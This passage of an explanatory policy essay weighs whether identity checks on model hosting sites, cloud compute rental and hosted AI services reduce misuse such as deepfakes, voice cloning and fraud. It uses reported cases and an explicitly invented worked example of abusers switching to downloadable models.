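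A hosting site such as Hugging Face could verify the identity of everyone who uploads or downloads certain models. This would cover many developers at once, and the site could remove models built to imitate a particular person. However, users can move to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models of real people. The news site 404 Media later found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had moved copies.

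Identity checks on uploads look more promising than checks on downloads, because far fewer people publish models than use them. Upload checks could help find someone who had published a model of an ex-partner's face. But most of the popular small models are already on private computers, and new checks would not remove those copies.

Cloud companies could identify anyone who rents AI chips. The compute proposals of 2021 to 2024 would have required this for foreigners or for very large training runs. The check would matter most for the largest open models. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, far more than a normal personal computer has, so most individuals would have to rent machines or use a hosted version.

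A threshold based on computing power does not work for small models. *OpenStamp* tested further training on a model with 7 billion weights, using about 60 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 2.5 × 10^18 operations. That is about 40 million times less than the 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and a good gaming computer could finish it in a few days. Cloning one voice takes far less computing power. Checking every rental of computing power, however small, would affect students and web developers but miss anyone who owns a suitable graphics card.

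### Who moves and who stays

The case against identity checks on hosted services is that they penalise the wrong companies. A hosted provider can filter requests, mark output and respond to the police. If it requires a passport and people can use a downloaded model without one, some users will choose the download, and the public will lose the filters and marks as well as a record of who those users are. Moving to a home computer may be a very good outcome for someone who wants to ask about an illness in private, but it is bad for the finance chief.

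Supporters of checks reply that most people will keep using hosted models because they are better or easier to use. The trade in resold access to Claude is good evidence for this, since Chinese developers pay for it even though DeepSeek and other Chinese companies offer their models as free downloads. But hosted models may not keep their lead in any one ability for long. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities through false accounts, all publish weights, so some of the abilities that a hosted provider protects with identity checks may end up in models that anyone can download.

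People also used hosted tools in many known abuse cases, including the invented train crash in Gansu, the fake Biden calls, the Storm-2139 images and this year's fake dating personas. The nudify sites that Mantzarlis tested are hosted services too, whatever models they run, so in principle a regulator could make them check users.

This record is biased towards hosted tools, because a company can notice abuse on its own servers and publish a report, while nobody monitors a home computer. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images offline. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, of making thousands of such images with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. The lead came from Instagram, which had reported his account, and not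 from an AI provider. In 2025 Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and making a new one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

So the reply holds much better for some abuses than for others. Checks on the strongest hacking tools cover abilities that downloadable models may not have for months, which gives others time to prepare. Checks on voice cloning add little, because a free package can already do almost everything the hosted service can, though the hosted service is easier to use.

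Ease of use may still matter a great deal, because an abuser who faces an identity check can give up instead of switching to another model. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful clips a month on a hosted service that marks 90% of them. When the service starts asking for passports, the makers of 300 clips give up, the makers of another 300 switch to a downloaded model that adds no mark, and the rest stay.

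| Harmful clips a month | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 900 | 360 |
| Unmarked | 100 | 340 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **700** |

The check leaves fewer harmful clips but more than three times as many unmarked ones. On these invented figures, it reduces total harm unless a mark removes more than about 56% of a clip's harm. The earlier estimate was that labels cut the influence of clips from ordinary posters by about 15%, so the check would reduce harm. If all 600 had moved and nobody had given up, the check would have increased harm, however small the effect of the marks.

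Nobody has published figures on what proportion of an AI service's abusers would switch to a downloadable model and what proportion would give up, and the split probably differs from one kind of abuser to another. A teenager who wants to make a fake image of a classmate on a phone may give up if the alternative is installing software on a computer with an expensive graphics card. A fraudster who expects to profit from a falling share price has a stronger incentive to spend a weekend setting it up.
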